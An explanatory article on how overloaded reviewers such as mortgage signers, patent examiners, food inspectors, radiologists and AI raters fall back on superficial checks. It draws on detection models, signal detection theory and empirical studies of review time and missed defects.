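# Shallow Review: How Overloaded Evaluators Fall Back on Superficial Checks, and What Follows

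## What shallow review is and how review errors are counted

Shallow review is the practice of approving or rejecting work by features that are quick to see, without examining its substance. It occurs when people must judge more material than they have time to read, as many auditors, content moderators, patent examiners, code reviewers and people who rate the output of AI systems normally must. Researchers have studied parts of the problem in factory inspection, radiology, accounting and, more recently, machine learning, and each field has its own vocabulary.

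Suppose an insurance office gives one reviewer 60 damage reports to review in an eight-hour day. Review means examining a report to decide whether to approve it. A defect is a fault that should prevent approval, such as an invoice for a repair that nobody carried out. Approving a defective report is a miss, and rejecting a report with no defects is a false alarm. If three of the 60 reports are defective, the prevalence of defects is 5%.

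Checking a report properly against its photographs and invoices takes 25 minutes, but the reviewer has only eight minutes for each. She could check 19 reports and leave 41 untouched, but the office expects 60 decisions, so she goes through all of them at a lower review depth, examining less of each report's substance. She is left to judge each report by whether its form is complete, its length is about usual, its summary sounds confident, and its totals add up. These surface features are only loosely related to quality, and a report with an invented invoice can have them all. Review depth is usually measured by time per item, which is easy to log. This measure is rough because an experienced reviewer may know which page tends to contain errors and spend her eight minutes there.

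After the US housing crash, the head of the document processing team at the mortgage servicer Ally Financial admitted in a deposition that he had signed foreclosure papers without reading them. His job was to check each file for accuracy and legal justification. According to the ABA Journal, he received 10,000 files a month, which left a minute and a half for each if he read for 250 hours a month without interruption. The inspector general of the US housing department, HUD OIG (2012), defined "robosigning" as signing documents automatically, with no due diligence review and no verification of the facts. It is the extreme case of shallow review, with a review depth of zero. The pressure came partly from the organisation. Federal Reserve testimony to the House Financial Services Committee in 2011 described mortgage servicers that had put timeliness ahead of quality and workload monitoring,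 and whose internal audits had failed to identify the weaknesses.

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, calls formal sign-off of this kind "ceremonial review". Its opposite is substantive review, in which the reviewer closely examines the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. *LAAF* interprets the literature as showing that ceremonial review tends to replace substantive review when reviewers have too much to do or when the material reads fluently enough.

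### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Factory inspection has the longest record of counting these errors. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, the human-factors researchers See, Drury and colleagues put the error rate of most inspection tasks at 20% to 30%, a figure that goes back to work from 1975. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks get down to about one error in a thousand. Misses, which let faulty parts leave the factory, are much more common than false alarms, which waste good parts. Too little inspection time leads to more misses, and too much leads to more false alarms. These findings come from inspecting physical parts, though Drury regards auditing as the same activity applied to systems.

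Accuracy combines two errors, approving defective items and rejecting sound ones, and it is nearly useless when defects are rare. If 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a reviewer who approves everything is 98% accurate, while one who reads the items, finds 15 of the defects and wrongly rejects 30 sound items is 96.5% accurate.

| | Approves everything | Reads the items |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 20 | 0 | 15 |
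| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms, among 980 sound items | 0 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 980 | 965 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 96.5% |

A reviewer who examines every item can score lower on accuracy than one who approves everything unread. Each defect she finds gives her one more correct decision than blanket approval, and each false alarm gives her one fewer, so she scores higher only if the defects she finds outnumber her false alarms. If *p* is the prevalence of defects, *h* the share of defects she finds and *f* the share of sound items she rejects, this condition is *p·h* > (1 − *p*)·*f*. At 2% prevalence, a reviewer who finds three quarters of the defects must keep false alarms below about 1.5% of sound items to beat blanket approval. Accuracy also gives a missed defect and a false alarm equal weight, which few organisations would accept.

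Meteorologists met this problem in 1884. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps had issued 2,803 regional forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and 96.6% of them were correct. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, shows that he caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time and would have required no study of the weather. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) traces the better measures that followed. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed scoring forecasts by the share of tornadoes correctly forecast minus the share of quiet periods wrongly forecast as tornadoes. Finley scores 0.52 on this measure and the constant forecast scores zero. In the queue of 1,000 items, the reader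 scores 0.72 and the reviewer who approves everything scores zero.

Peirce's measure requires knowing how many defects there were, and in most review queues nobody knows. False alarms tend to come to light because whoever produced the sound work complains, but a missed defect stays among the approved items until it does harm, and some are never found. Finley had a similar problem. He conceded that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory, and an unreported tornado would have counted in favour of a "no tornado" forecast. Rarity also makes defects harder to catch, because people miss a target more often when it seldom appears (the low-prevalence effect).

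### What shallow review is not

A reviewer may miss a fault because they never looked at it, or because they looked and did not recognise it, which is a lack of skill. Radiology can separate the two because eye trackers record where a reader looks. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* summarises work in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist's eyes never settled on the nodule. In another 25%, they settled on it for less than 600 milliseconds and moved on, with no sign that the radiologist had noticed anything of interest. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes this as a recognition error. In the remaining 45%, the radiologist looked at the nodule for longer and still judged wrongly.

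More time might help readers catch many of the nodules that nobody looked at, and perhaps some of those that got a glance. It would probably help less with nodules that readers looked at longer but misjudged, where they need training or clearer criteria. The figures are good evidence that looking and judging can fail separately, and a manager who sends an overloaded team on a training course is addressing errors of judgment when the problem is a failure to look. But the figures don't measure haste, since a reader can also overlook a spot through a poor search pattern, and the 600-millisecond line is a convention.

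Corruption is easier to distinguish from shallow review in principle. A corrupt reviewer approves a defective item for gain, however much time they have, whereas an overloaded reviewer would have rejected it if they had found the fault. The distinction is less clear in practice when someone certifies that they read something they didn't, because that is a false assurance whatever the motive. Still, a more scrupulous person at the Ally desk, given the same 10,000 files a month, would have either built up an enormous backlog or signed files without reading them.

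Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the AI Act's rules on human oversight, names this bias and describes it as a possible tendency to trust a high-risk system's output automatically or too much. The article requires providers to enable the people who oversee such systems to stay aware of it.

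*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The system was a simulation with a high error rate, so the size of the drop will not carry over directly to a hospital, but a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the result for the very experienced group.

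Automation bias and shallow review overlap but are not the same. The insurance reviewer can skim without using any software, and a radiologist can examine an image closely and still defer to the software. Workload connects the two, because a hurried reviewer relies on surface features, and a machine's recommendation is an unusually persuasive one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency about automated systems arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, likewise list workload, tiredness and task complexity among the causes of automation bias. They note that the company deploying a system controls several of these causes, while the Act places the duty of awareness on the provider. They add that the bias is hard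 to prove in a given case, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have concluded.

Deliberate sampling can look like neglect to an outsider, since most items go through unread. An auditor who picks 100 of the 1,000 items at random and examines each in full will find two of the 20 defects on average. That is few, but the auditor knows how many items went unexamined and can estimate how common defects are among them. The auditor can also state how uncertain that estimate is. A sample of this size would contain no defects about one time in eight. A skim of all 1,000 items doesn't support such an estimate, because it finds only the visible defects.

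### When skimming is sensible

In many queues, reading every item in full is not worth the time. Suppose five more minutes on each of the 1,000 items would reveal ten more defects. That comes to 5,000 minutes, or a little over eight hours per extra defect. Eight hours is too long to spend finding a spelling mistake in an internal newsletter, but it is worth spending to find an unlawful eviction. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how quickly it reveals more defects, a relation known as the detection curve, and on how much a missed defect harms the person affected, who is often not the person paying for the review.

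Skimming becomes a failure when that calculation favors a closer reading and the reviewer skims anyway because the quota leaves no choice. It also fails when surface features stop tracking the substance. Tidy formatting was some evidence of care when it took care to produce, but software that formats everything tidily removes that connection, even if the reviewer's habits stay the same. Skimming can also fail when other people take the approval to mean that someone read the document. A colleague who says "I only glanced at it" misleads nobody, but a court that receives a signed foreclosure document assumes that someone has read the file, so it omits checks of its own.

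### Finding defects and deterring them

Review finds defects in submitted items and discourages people from submitting defective ones later. Tax audits give an idea of how much this deterrence can be worth. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing US taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12 in revenue. Much of that revenue comes after the audit. Using randomly assigned audits, they found that the effect on a taxpayer's future payments was worth at least three times what the audit itself brought in. The estimate covers only audited taxpayers, so it leaves out anyone who pays more carefully after hearing about someone else's audit.

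Shallow checks immediately let more defects through, but deterrence can last longer because it depends on what people expect a reviewer to catch. In the insurance office, invented invoices go through from the first hurried afternoon, yet claimants who believe that someone checks the invoices will keep sending honest ones for a while. Once they learn that nobody does, they become careless or dishonest about the invoices but still take care over the totals and the completeness of the form, because the reviewer looks at those. Economists treat this adjustment as a game between claimants and reviewers. When the number of defects found falls, a manager can't tell from that alone whether deterrence is working or reviewers have stopped looking.

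### Raters, reward models and LLM judges

The same two jobs, and the same shortage of time, turn up in the making of AI systems, where three terms need explaining.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, a human rater picks the one they prefer, and training makes answers like it more likely. The rater is a reviewer working through a queue of answers, in which a defect might be a false statement or a bug in a program. If the rater prefers a flawed answer because it reads well, that counts as a miss, and training then pushes the model towards whatever made the answer read well.

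A reward model is a second model that predicts the ratings. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers use the reward model in place of raters. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score *r*. In the usual set-up, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit choices that raters have already made. Those choices are its only information about quality, so if hurried raters favoured long answers, length will raise the score.

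An LLM judge is a large language model that follows written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. A reward model, by contrast, learns its grading standard from ratings. Developers use LLM judges to compare models, filter training data, and review code and documents that once went to human reviewers.

LLM judges appeal largely because they can review more material than people can. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, argues that human review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. The argument assumes that anyone can submit more with little effort or expense, while the reviewers or their employer remain responsible for errors. Its example is the preprint server arXiv, whose computer science section stopped accepting review and position papers that had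 not passed peer review in 2025, after a surge that arXiv attributed largely to writing with language models. In 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. An LLM judge could read all those papers, but *Flow-by-Flow* points out that delegating judgement to AI carries the same risk of confident invention that the review was meant to contain.

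## How reviewer time is spread over a queue, and what changes when it is cut

Reviewers can keep up only if the work that arrives fits the time they have. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses this as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time one item takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. In the insurance office, V is 60 reports a day, L is 25 minutes and C is 480 minutes. Reviewing a day's reports would take 1,500 minutes, about three times what the reviewer has.

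*Flow-by-Flow* presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L is hard to determine. Few institutions write down how deep a review should go, so a manager can restore the balance on paper by deciding that eight minutes was always enough.

When the condition fails, the office can let reports wait, check fewer of them and let the rest through unread, or check each one less thoroughly. If the reviewer completes 19 proper checks a day and 60 reports arrive, about 820 are waiting after 20 working days, and clearing them would take another 43 days with no new arrivals. A backlog can absorb a temporary surge, such as the one in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. Trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI. A backlog can't absorb a year of such months. Checking each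 report less thoroughly is the easiest option to slip into, because the queue stays short, every report gets a decision, and the office's statistics don't show the lost depth.

Hiring raises C, but it delays overload by less than one might expect when the workload compounds. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years if the load grows by 30% a year.

Besides reading, the time per item in *Flow-by-Flow* includes the work of responding to a judgement, such as writing a reasoned rejection. Approvals usually need no reasons, so a reviewer who is short of time can save some by approving.

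### What a minute of checking buys

How much harm a time cut does depends on the detection curve. In a simple version, the probability of finding a defect within *t* minutes is

d(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which the reviewer finds a defect that is there. Each minute catches the same fraction of whatever the earlier minutes left. With λ = 0.2 per minute, the reviewer has an 18% chance of finding the defect in the first minute, 55% within four minutes and 91% within twelve.

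Suppose she has 480 minutes, divides them equally, and faces a queue of short forms of which 5% are defective.

| Items | Minutes each | Defects in the queue | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 60 | 8 | 3 | 2.39 | 0.61 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| 120 | 4 | 6 | 3.30 | 2.70 |
| 240 | 2 | 12 | 3.96 | 8.04 |

When the queue grows from 40 items to 120, the expected number of misses rises about fifteenfold, because there are three times as many defects and each is five times as likely to get past the reviewer.

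The number of defects found also rises, from 1.8 to 3.3. A manager who judges the team by the defects it reports would conclude that review had improved. *Flow-by-Flow* describes the same problem in institutions, which react to the errors they observe even though the damage comes from unobserved errors.

Early cuts to review time seem to do little harm, but later cuts of the same size do much more. Going from twelve minutes to ten raises the chance of missing a defect from 9% to 14%, whereas going from four minutes to two raises it from 45% to 67%. An office that sees little change after cutting two minutes can therefore infer very little about the effect of cutting two more.

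The curve is an assumption, and real ones will differ. It climbs towards 100%, but a reviewer would miss some defects however long she looked, like the lung nodules that radiologists stared at and still misjudged. The curve also doesn't account for tiredness.

### Skimming everything or checking a sample

With 120 items and 480 minutes, the reviewer could also pick 40 items at random and spend twelve minutes on each. On average, those 40 contain two of the six defects, and she finds 1.8. If she skims all 120 at four minutes each, she finds an average of 3.3, because on this curve the first minute spent on an item is always more likely to reveal a defect than a later minute.

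That changes if she has to get oriented before she can find any defects. Say she needs three minutes per item to see what the claim is about, which policy applies and where the invoices are. Skimming then leaves her one useful minute per item, and she finds 1.1 defects, while the sample leaves her nine and she finds 1.7. The two plans break even when orientation takes about 2.3 minutes, and at four minutes she finds nothing by skimming. With three minutes of orientation, the best plan is between the two, where she reviews about 63 items for 7.6 minutes each and finds 1.9 defects.

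So spreading time thinly suits short, self-contained items, such as single photographs or one-line transactions, but works badly for long ones. Someone reviewing a company's accounts or a large change to a program may need an hour to understand how the parts fit together. If she spends half an hour on each of twice as many, she barely reviews any of them. An overloaded reviewer of long items would usually catch more by taking fewer and reading them properly. She could do better than choosing at random by picking the ones that look suspicious, as long as appearance is still a guide to quality.

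Many institutions don't allow this. A patent office has to decide every application, and a court cannot leave two thirds of its cases unread.

### When a reviewer decides to stop

So far we have assumed that the workload fixes the time per item, but reviewers often have some choice. A reviewer who weighs effort against benefit will keep looking until the expected gain from another minute no longer justifies the time. Economists would call this rational checking, and when she stops depends heavily on how common she believes defects are.

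Let *p* be her belief, before she starts, that the item is defective. Each minute without a find makes a defect less likely, so after *t* minutes her belief has dropped to

π(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λt))

The next minute is worth about λ × π(t) × B, where B is the value to her of catching a defect. Suppose a catch is worth 200 minutes of her time and λ is again 0.2. She should stop once π(t) falls to 2.5%, because 0.2 × 0.025 × 200 is one minute. If she initially believes that 10% of items are defective, she stops after 7.3 minutes. If she believes 5%, she stops after 3.6 minutes. If she believes 2%, she shouldn't open the item at all.

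If the reviewer starts with a correct estimate of the defect rate, and that rate is above 2.5%, then 2.5% of the items she approves will be defective whatever the original rate was, because she stops looking at an item once its chance of being defective falls to 2.5%. Suppose the people submitting work halve their defect rate from 10% to 5%. The whole benefit is time saved on review, since she now misses 2.4 defects per 100 items submitted, compared with 2.3 before.

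A wrong belief about the defect rate does more harm. A reviewer who thinks 2% of items are defective when the true rate is 10% lets all of them through, and since she finds no defects, she gets no evidence that her estimate is wrong.

Overload changes this calculation by raising what a reviewer gives up when she spends another minute on an item. She gives up little if nothing else is waiting, but with 100 items in the queue she gives up whatever she would have found in the next one, so she stops earlier on each. She also weighs a catch by its value to her, so if a miss harms a stranger while a late decision brings her a penalty, stopping early is rational for her even though it is bad for everyone else.

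### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

Testing any of this on real reviewers requires the same person to review the same kind of item with less time. This happens at the US Patent and Trademark Office, which sets the hours examiners get per application by the technology and the examiner's grade on the civil service pay scale. Each promotion cuts the allotment by 10% to 15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half the time of one at GS-7.

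Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. In that time they read it, search earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), compare these with the claimed invention, write up any rejection and answer the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can set out a reason to reject it, even if they only lacked the time to do so. In a 2010 consultants' report for the patent office, one junior examiner described working under these limits as "essentially fighting for my life".

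Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used the promotions as a natural experiment. They obtained staff rosters through freedom of information requests and matched them to 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners had decided by July 2012. They compared each examiner with herself at different grades, so permanent differences in strictness between examiners don't affect the comparison. Supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to be receiving better inventions.

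| Grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | 0 |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +2.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +6.4 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +10.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +13.5 |
| GS-13 with partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.1 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +19.0 |

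The grant rate rises at every step. The office granted 68% of applications in the data, so 19 points is a large effect. It shrinks to 10.8 points when Frakes and Wasserman control separately for years of experience, and to 9.3 when they follow only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14. Across these estimates, halving the time raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 points. Using the 19-point estimate, they calculate that giving every examiner GS-7 hours would mean 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

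They also looked at which work examiners dropped. A rejection for lack of novelty needs one earlier document that already describes the invention. A rejection for obviousness usually takes longer, because the examiner has to combine several documents and argue that a skilled person would have seen the connection. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of rejections that rested on obviousness fell by 4.4 percentage points, against an overall average of 45%. The share of cited prior art that the examiner rather than the applicant had found fell by 4.0 points, against an average of 55%. Both measures are crude, because the citation data cover only applications that became patents, and a recorded obviousness rejection might concern one claim or all of them.

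A higher grant rate alone does not show that examiners are missing more problems, since those with plenty of time might be rejecting good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman therefore asked whether the extra patents were worse than the rest, in which case average quality should fall as the grant rate rises. Owners must pay to keep a US patent in force, so renewal roughly indicates what a patent is worth to them. Patents granted at GS-14 were about 22 points less likely to be renewed at four years than those granted at GS-7, and 42 points less likely at eight years.

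These falls are in the predicted direction, but they are too big for the extra grants alone to explain. The extra grants make up roughly a quarter of what a GS-14 examiner approves, so even if the owners had abandoned every one of them, the eight-year renewal rate would have dropped by only about 23 points. Something else must also have lowered renewals, so the 42-point fall can't be used to estimate how many bad patents got through. Citations by later patents are weaker evidence, because they rise up to GS-11, then decline, and end close to where they began.

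### Could something else explain the extra grants?

Experience is the obvious rival explanation, since promoted examiners have also been in the job longer. In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) had already shown that more experienced examiners cite less prior art, grant more patents and more often grant them without a single rejection. That could reflect growing skill, growing laziness or closeness to the industry. Lemley and Sampat had no data on grades and mostly compared different examiners at one point in time.

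The pattern changed when Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners over the years. Holding grade constant, the grant rate rose by about 8 percentage points in the first few years, levelled off, and then fell back to where it had started by year 14. Within each grade, the rate jumped on promotion and later drifted down. Examiners who had been at GS-14 for nine years or more had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. If experience made examiners lenient, the rate should have kept climbing. The pattern looks more like examiners learning to find grounds for rejection, then losing some of the time they need to do it when they are promoted.

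Selection could produce a similar pattern if the office promotes lenient examiners, or if strict ones leave. Comparing each examiner with herself removes most of this problem, and the result holds among those who went through every promotion. The effect on examiners who rise quickly through the lower grades remains uncertain, because they rarely stay in one grade long enough for anyone to separate the effects of promotion and experience.

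Promotion also brings more pay and, near the top, more independence. Pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises within a grade and their grant rates don't jump when they do. Independence is harder to rule out, because examiners start signing some decisions alone at the upper GS-13 step and sign all of them at GS-14. But grant rates had already risen with earlier promotions, which didn't change the formal rules on supervision. Supervisors may still have relaxed informally, but examiners who had merely stopped caring would have had little reason to give up only the slow work. Obviousness rejections, which are slow to prepare, fell the most and the most consistently, while rejections on the ground that the invention was useless or not the kind of thing one can patent did not fall at all.

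The random assignment is slightly imperfect. Examiners cannot influence the share of their applications that comes from large companies, so it should not change with their grade, yet it rose by 3.8 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-11. It barely changed after that, so the results for the higher grades are more reliable. The pattern is slightly weaker but still holds after Frakes and Wasserman account for applicants who pay to continue after a final rejection.

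The most direct challenge comes from *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), a thesis written largely while Wilson-deGrazia worked at the patent office. It examined why senior examiners so often approve an application in their first formal decision. He and two co-authors attributed most of the increase with seniority to learning. Senior examiners more often use "examiner's amendments", in which they agree on the necessary changes to a claim with the applicant and then allow it, skipping a round of rejection. This saved time without lowering quality, they found, so quick approvals are poor evidence of rubber-stamping. But the finding concerns first decisions, not the overall grant rate, and learning would not obviously produce a jump at each promotion. The thesis also still found a difference in examination quality between junior and GS-14 examiners.

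### Drug patents that two offices examined

A follow-up study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), addresses several of these doubts because it has a better measure of quality and a change in hours unrelated to promotion. It examines patents on drugs approved for sale in the United States. Most of these inventions also have a "twin" application at the European Patent Office, which applies similar legal standards and spends much more on each application. If the American examiner granted a patent and the Europeans refused its twin, the American grant is more likely to have been a mistake. The Europeans make mistakes too, but an American grant paired with a European refusal is 3.4 times as common as the reverse.

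The study separates patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as the dosage or the way a patient takes it. Examiners can look up an active ingredient's chemical structure with good search tools and judge it by fairly clear rules. Deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes a wider search and more judgement. The detection curve's λ is probably higher for active ingredients, so cutting examiners' hours should reduce detection less for those patents.

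Frakes and Wasserman compared patents that examiners decided in the year before a promotion with those decided in the year after. For secondary patents, the share whose matching European application succeeded fell by 9.7 percentage points after promotion, from an average of 86%. For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be chance, though there were only 162 observations for active ingredients. The effect was also stronger where the American examiner could not have read the European search report, which would have saved some of the time lost to promotion.

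In February 2010, the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, and the quality measures for secondary patents then jumped. The reform involved no promotions, so neither higher pay nor lighter supervision can explain the jump. Because it reached everyone on the same day, something else that changed that year could also explain the jump. But the promotion results show the same pattern, and the two comparisons have different weaknesses. Together they make a good case that time was the cause, at least for applications that are hard to search.

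Extra hours only help if examiners spend them searching, and whether the benefit would justify the cost is a separate question. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) points to examiners who cut and paste their rejections, and concludes that the office cannot just give examiners more time and hope for more thorough work. This fits the stopping rule above, since an examiner who gains nothing from another hour of search may use the extra time to work at an easier pace.

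### Food inspectors late in the day

Unlike patent examiners, who work on one application for many hours, food-safety inspectors visit several kitchens in a day, and their records show what happens over a shift. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, collected 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. On average, inspectors spent about an hour on each visit and found 2.4 violations.

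Inspectors had little freedom to save the cleaner kitchens for the afternoon, which would have biased the data, because health departments told them to go by due dates and to group nearby places together. The analysis also compares visits by the same inspector to the same establishment and accounts for the lunchtime rush. Because inspectors need evidence to cite a violation, Ibanez and Toffel attribute lower counts to missed or unreported violations rather than to inspectors having been too strict in the morning.

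Inspectors report 3.73% fewer violations on a visit for each hour they have already spent inspecting that day, according to the later estimates in the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. After four hours, that comes to about 14% fewer than at the start of the day. Part of the drop comes from tired inspectors making shorter visits, which shrink by 3.1% for each hour already worked. The rest comes from finding fewer violations per hour on site, a rate that falls by about 1.9%.

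Wanting to go home has a different effect on inspectors. Ibanez and Toffel used the length of the previous inspection of the same place to identify visits that were likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time. These visits were 4.3% shorter and produced 5.0% fewer violations, but violations per hour did not detectably change, so the inspectors were working at their normal pace and stopping sooner.

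The inspectors were also selective about what they skipped. When a visit threatened to run late, citations for minor violations, such as improper use of gloves, fell by 6.3%. The fall in citations for critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness, was too small to distinguish from zero. Fatigue appeared to reduce both, though the estimate for critical violations is less certain. An inspector who is short of time can still prioritize dangerous violations, but a tired one may overlook them too.

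The same records offer some evidence on how inspectors' beliefs affect their work. For each extra violation inspectors found at one establishment, they found about 1.7% more at the next, unrelated one. They found about 8% more if the previous establishment had clearly got worse since its last inspection, but a clear improvement there made no detectable difference. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad inspection worsens the inspector's mood and also raises her estimate of how common violations are. The records can't separate these two effects, but the stopping rule predicts the second. Inspectors stayed only slightly longer, though, and mostly found more per hour. Expecting violations seems to have changed how hard they looked more than how long, and that change would be hard to see in a log of minutes per item.

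*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the published version of the study, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if departments removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled those of a bad previous visit. This is an upper bound, since no department can arrange for every inspection to follow a dirty kitchen. Some of the gain still looks inexpensive, because inspectors told Ibanez and Toffel that departments could limit or even out the number of visits per day, often at no extra cost.

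## Why inspectors miss rare defects and tire in long sessions

Psychologists began studying declines like the food inspectors' during the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more often they missed the blips submarines made on the screen. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

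Mackworth had volunteers watch a plain dial for two hours. Its pointer jumped one step about every second, and they had to press a button when, at rare and irregular moments, it jumped two. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review from the early 1990s, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this drop the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full drop occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

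One explanation is that close watching uses up attention faster than the watcher can restore it. This fits the finding that detection falls more steeply when events come quickly, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. Another explanation is boredom. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the session could reduce or remove the decline, and in 1958 Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it. Urging the volunteers to pay attention had no effect. A phone call could easily rouse a bored person but seems unlikely to restore depleted attention.

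The third explanation is that volunteers start out expecting more signals than they get, and become less willing to report one as they learn the true rate. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and found strong support for this. Falling expectations also explain why false alarms usually decline along with detections, which exhaustion alone would not predict. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, concludes that each explanation is partly right and that their importance varies by task.

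### Missing what seldom appears

Someone watching Mackworth's dial has one chance to see each double jump, but a reviewer can look at a damage report for as long as her workload allows. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, studied this kind of untimed search with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Each image stayed on the screen until the person decided whether it contained a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This rise in misses as targets become rarer is called the low-prevalence effect. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women.

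Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the higher miss rate for rare targets to two changes in how people search. People adopt a stricter criterion, so they need more evidence before they call something a target. They also lower their quitting threshold, the point at which they give up and answer that nothing is there. "No" answers became faster as targets became rarer, while the time people took to answer "yes" stayed about the same. A simple preference for one answer over the other should have affected the speed of both, so it does not explain this pattern. When 98% of images contained a target, people missed very few targets but raised many more false alarms.

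Eye tracking supports both changes. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare, which fits quitting sooner. Other studies found that people were more likely to look directly at a rare target and dismiss it, which fits a stricter criterion. The balance between the two causes may depend on the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a 2024 paper, disputes the role of early quitting when the display is moving.

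Under the stopping rule in the previous section, a reviewer who expects few defects should quit sooner. The volunteers did so without any calculation, in experiments where nothing else was competing for their time.

### Telling ability from reluctance

A reviewer who misses more defects may have become worse at telling defective items from sound ones, or she may have become more reluctant to reject anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, that defective items look more suspicious on average, and that she rejects whatever exceeds some cut-off. If *H* is the share of defective items she rejects and *F* the share of sound items she rejects, then

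d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that defective and sound items make on an inspector, and it is zero if she is guessing. The criterion, c, measures where she sets her cut-off for rejecting items. It is zero when she is as likely to miss a defective item as to reject a sound one, and it rises as she becomes more reluctant to reject.

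*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) illustrates this with ten volunteers who searched for a tool among photographs of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. When half of the displays contained a tool, they found 90% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other displays (z = 1.28 and −2.46), which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 3.7 and a criterion (c) of 0.59. When 2% of displays contained a tool, they found 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06% (z = 0.50 and −3.24), so d′ was still 3.7 but c rose to 1.37.

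| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

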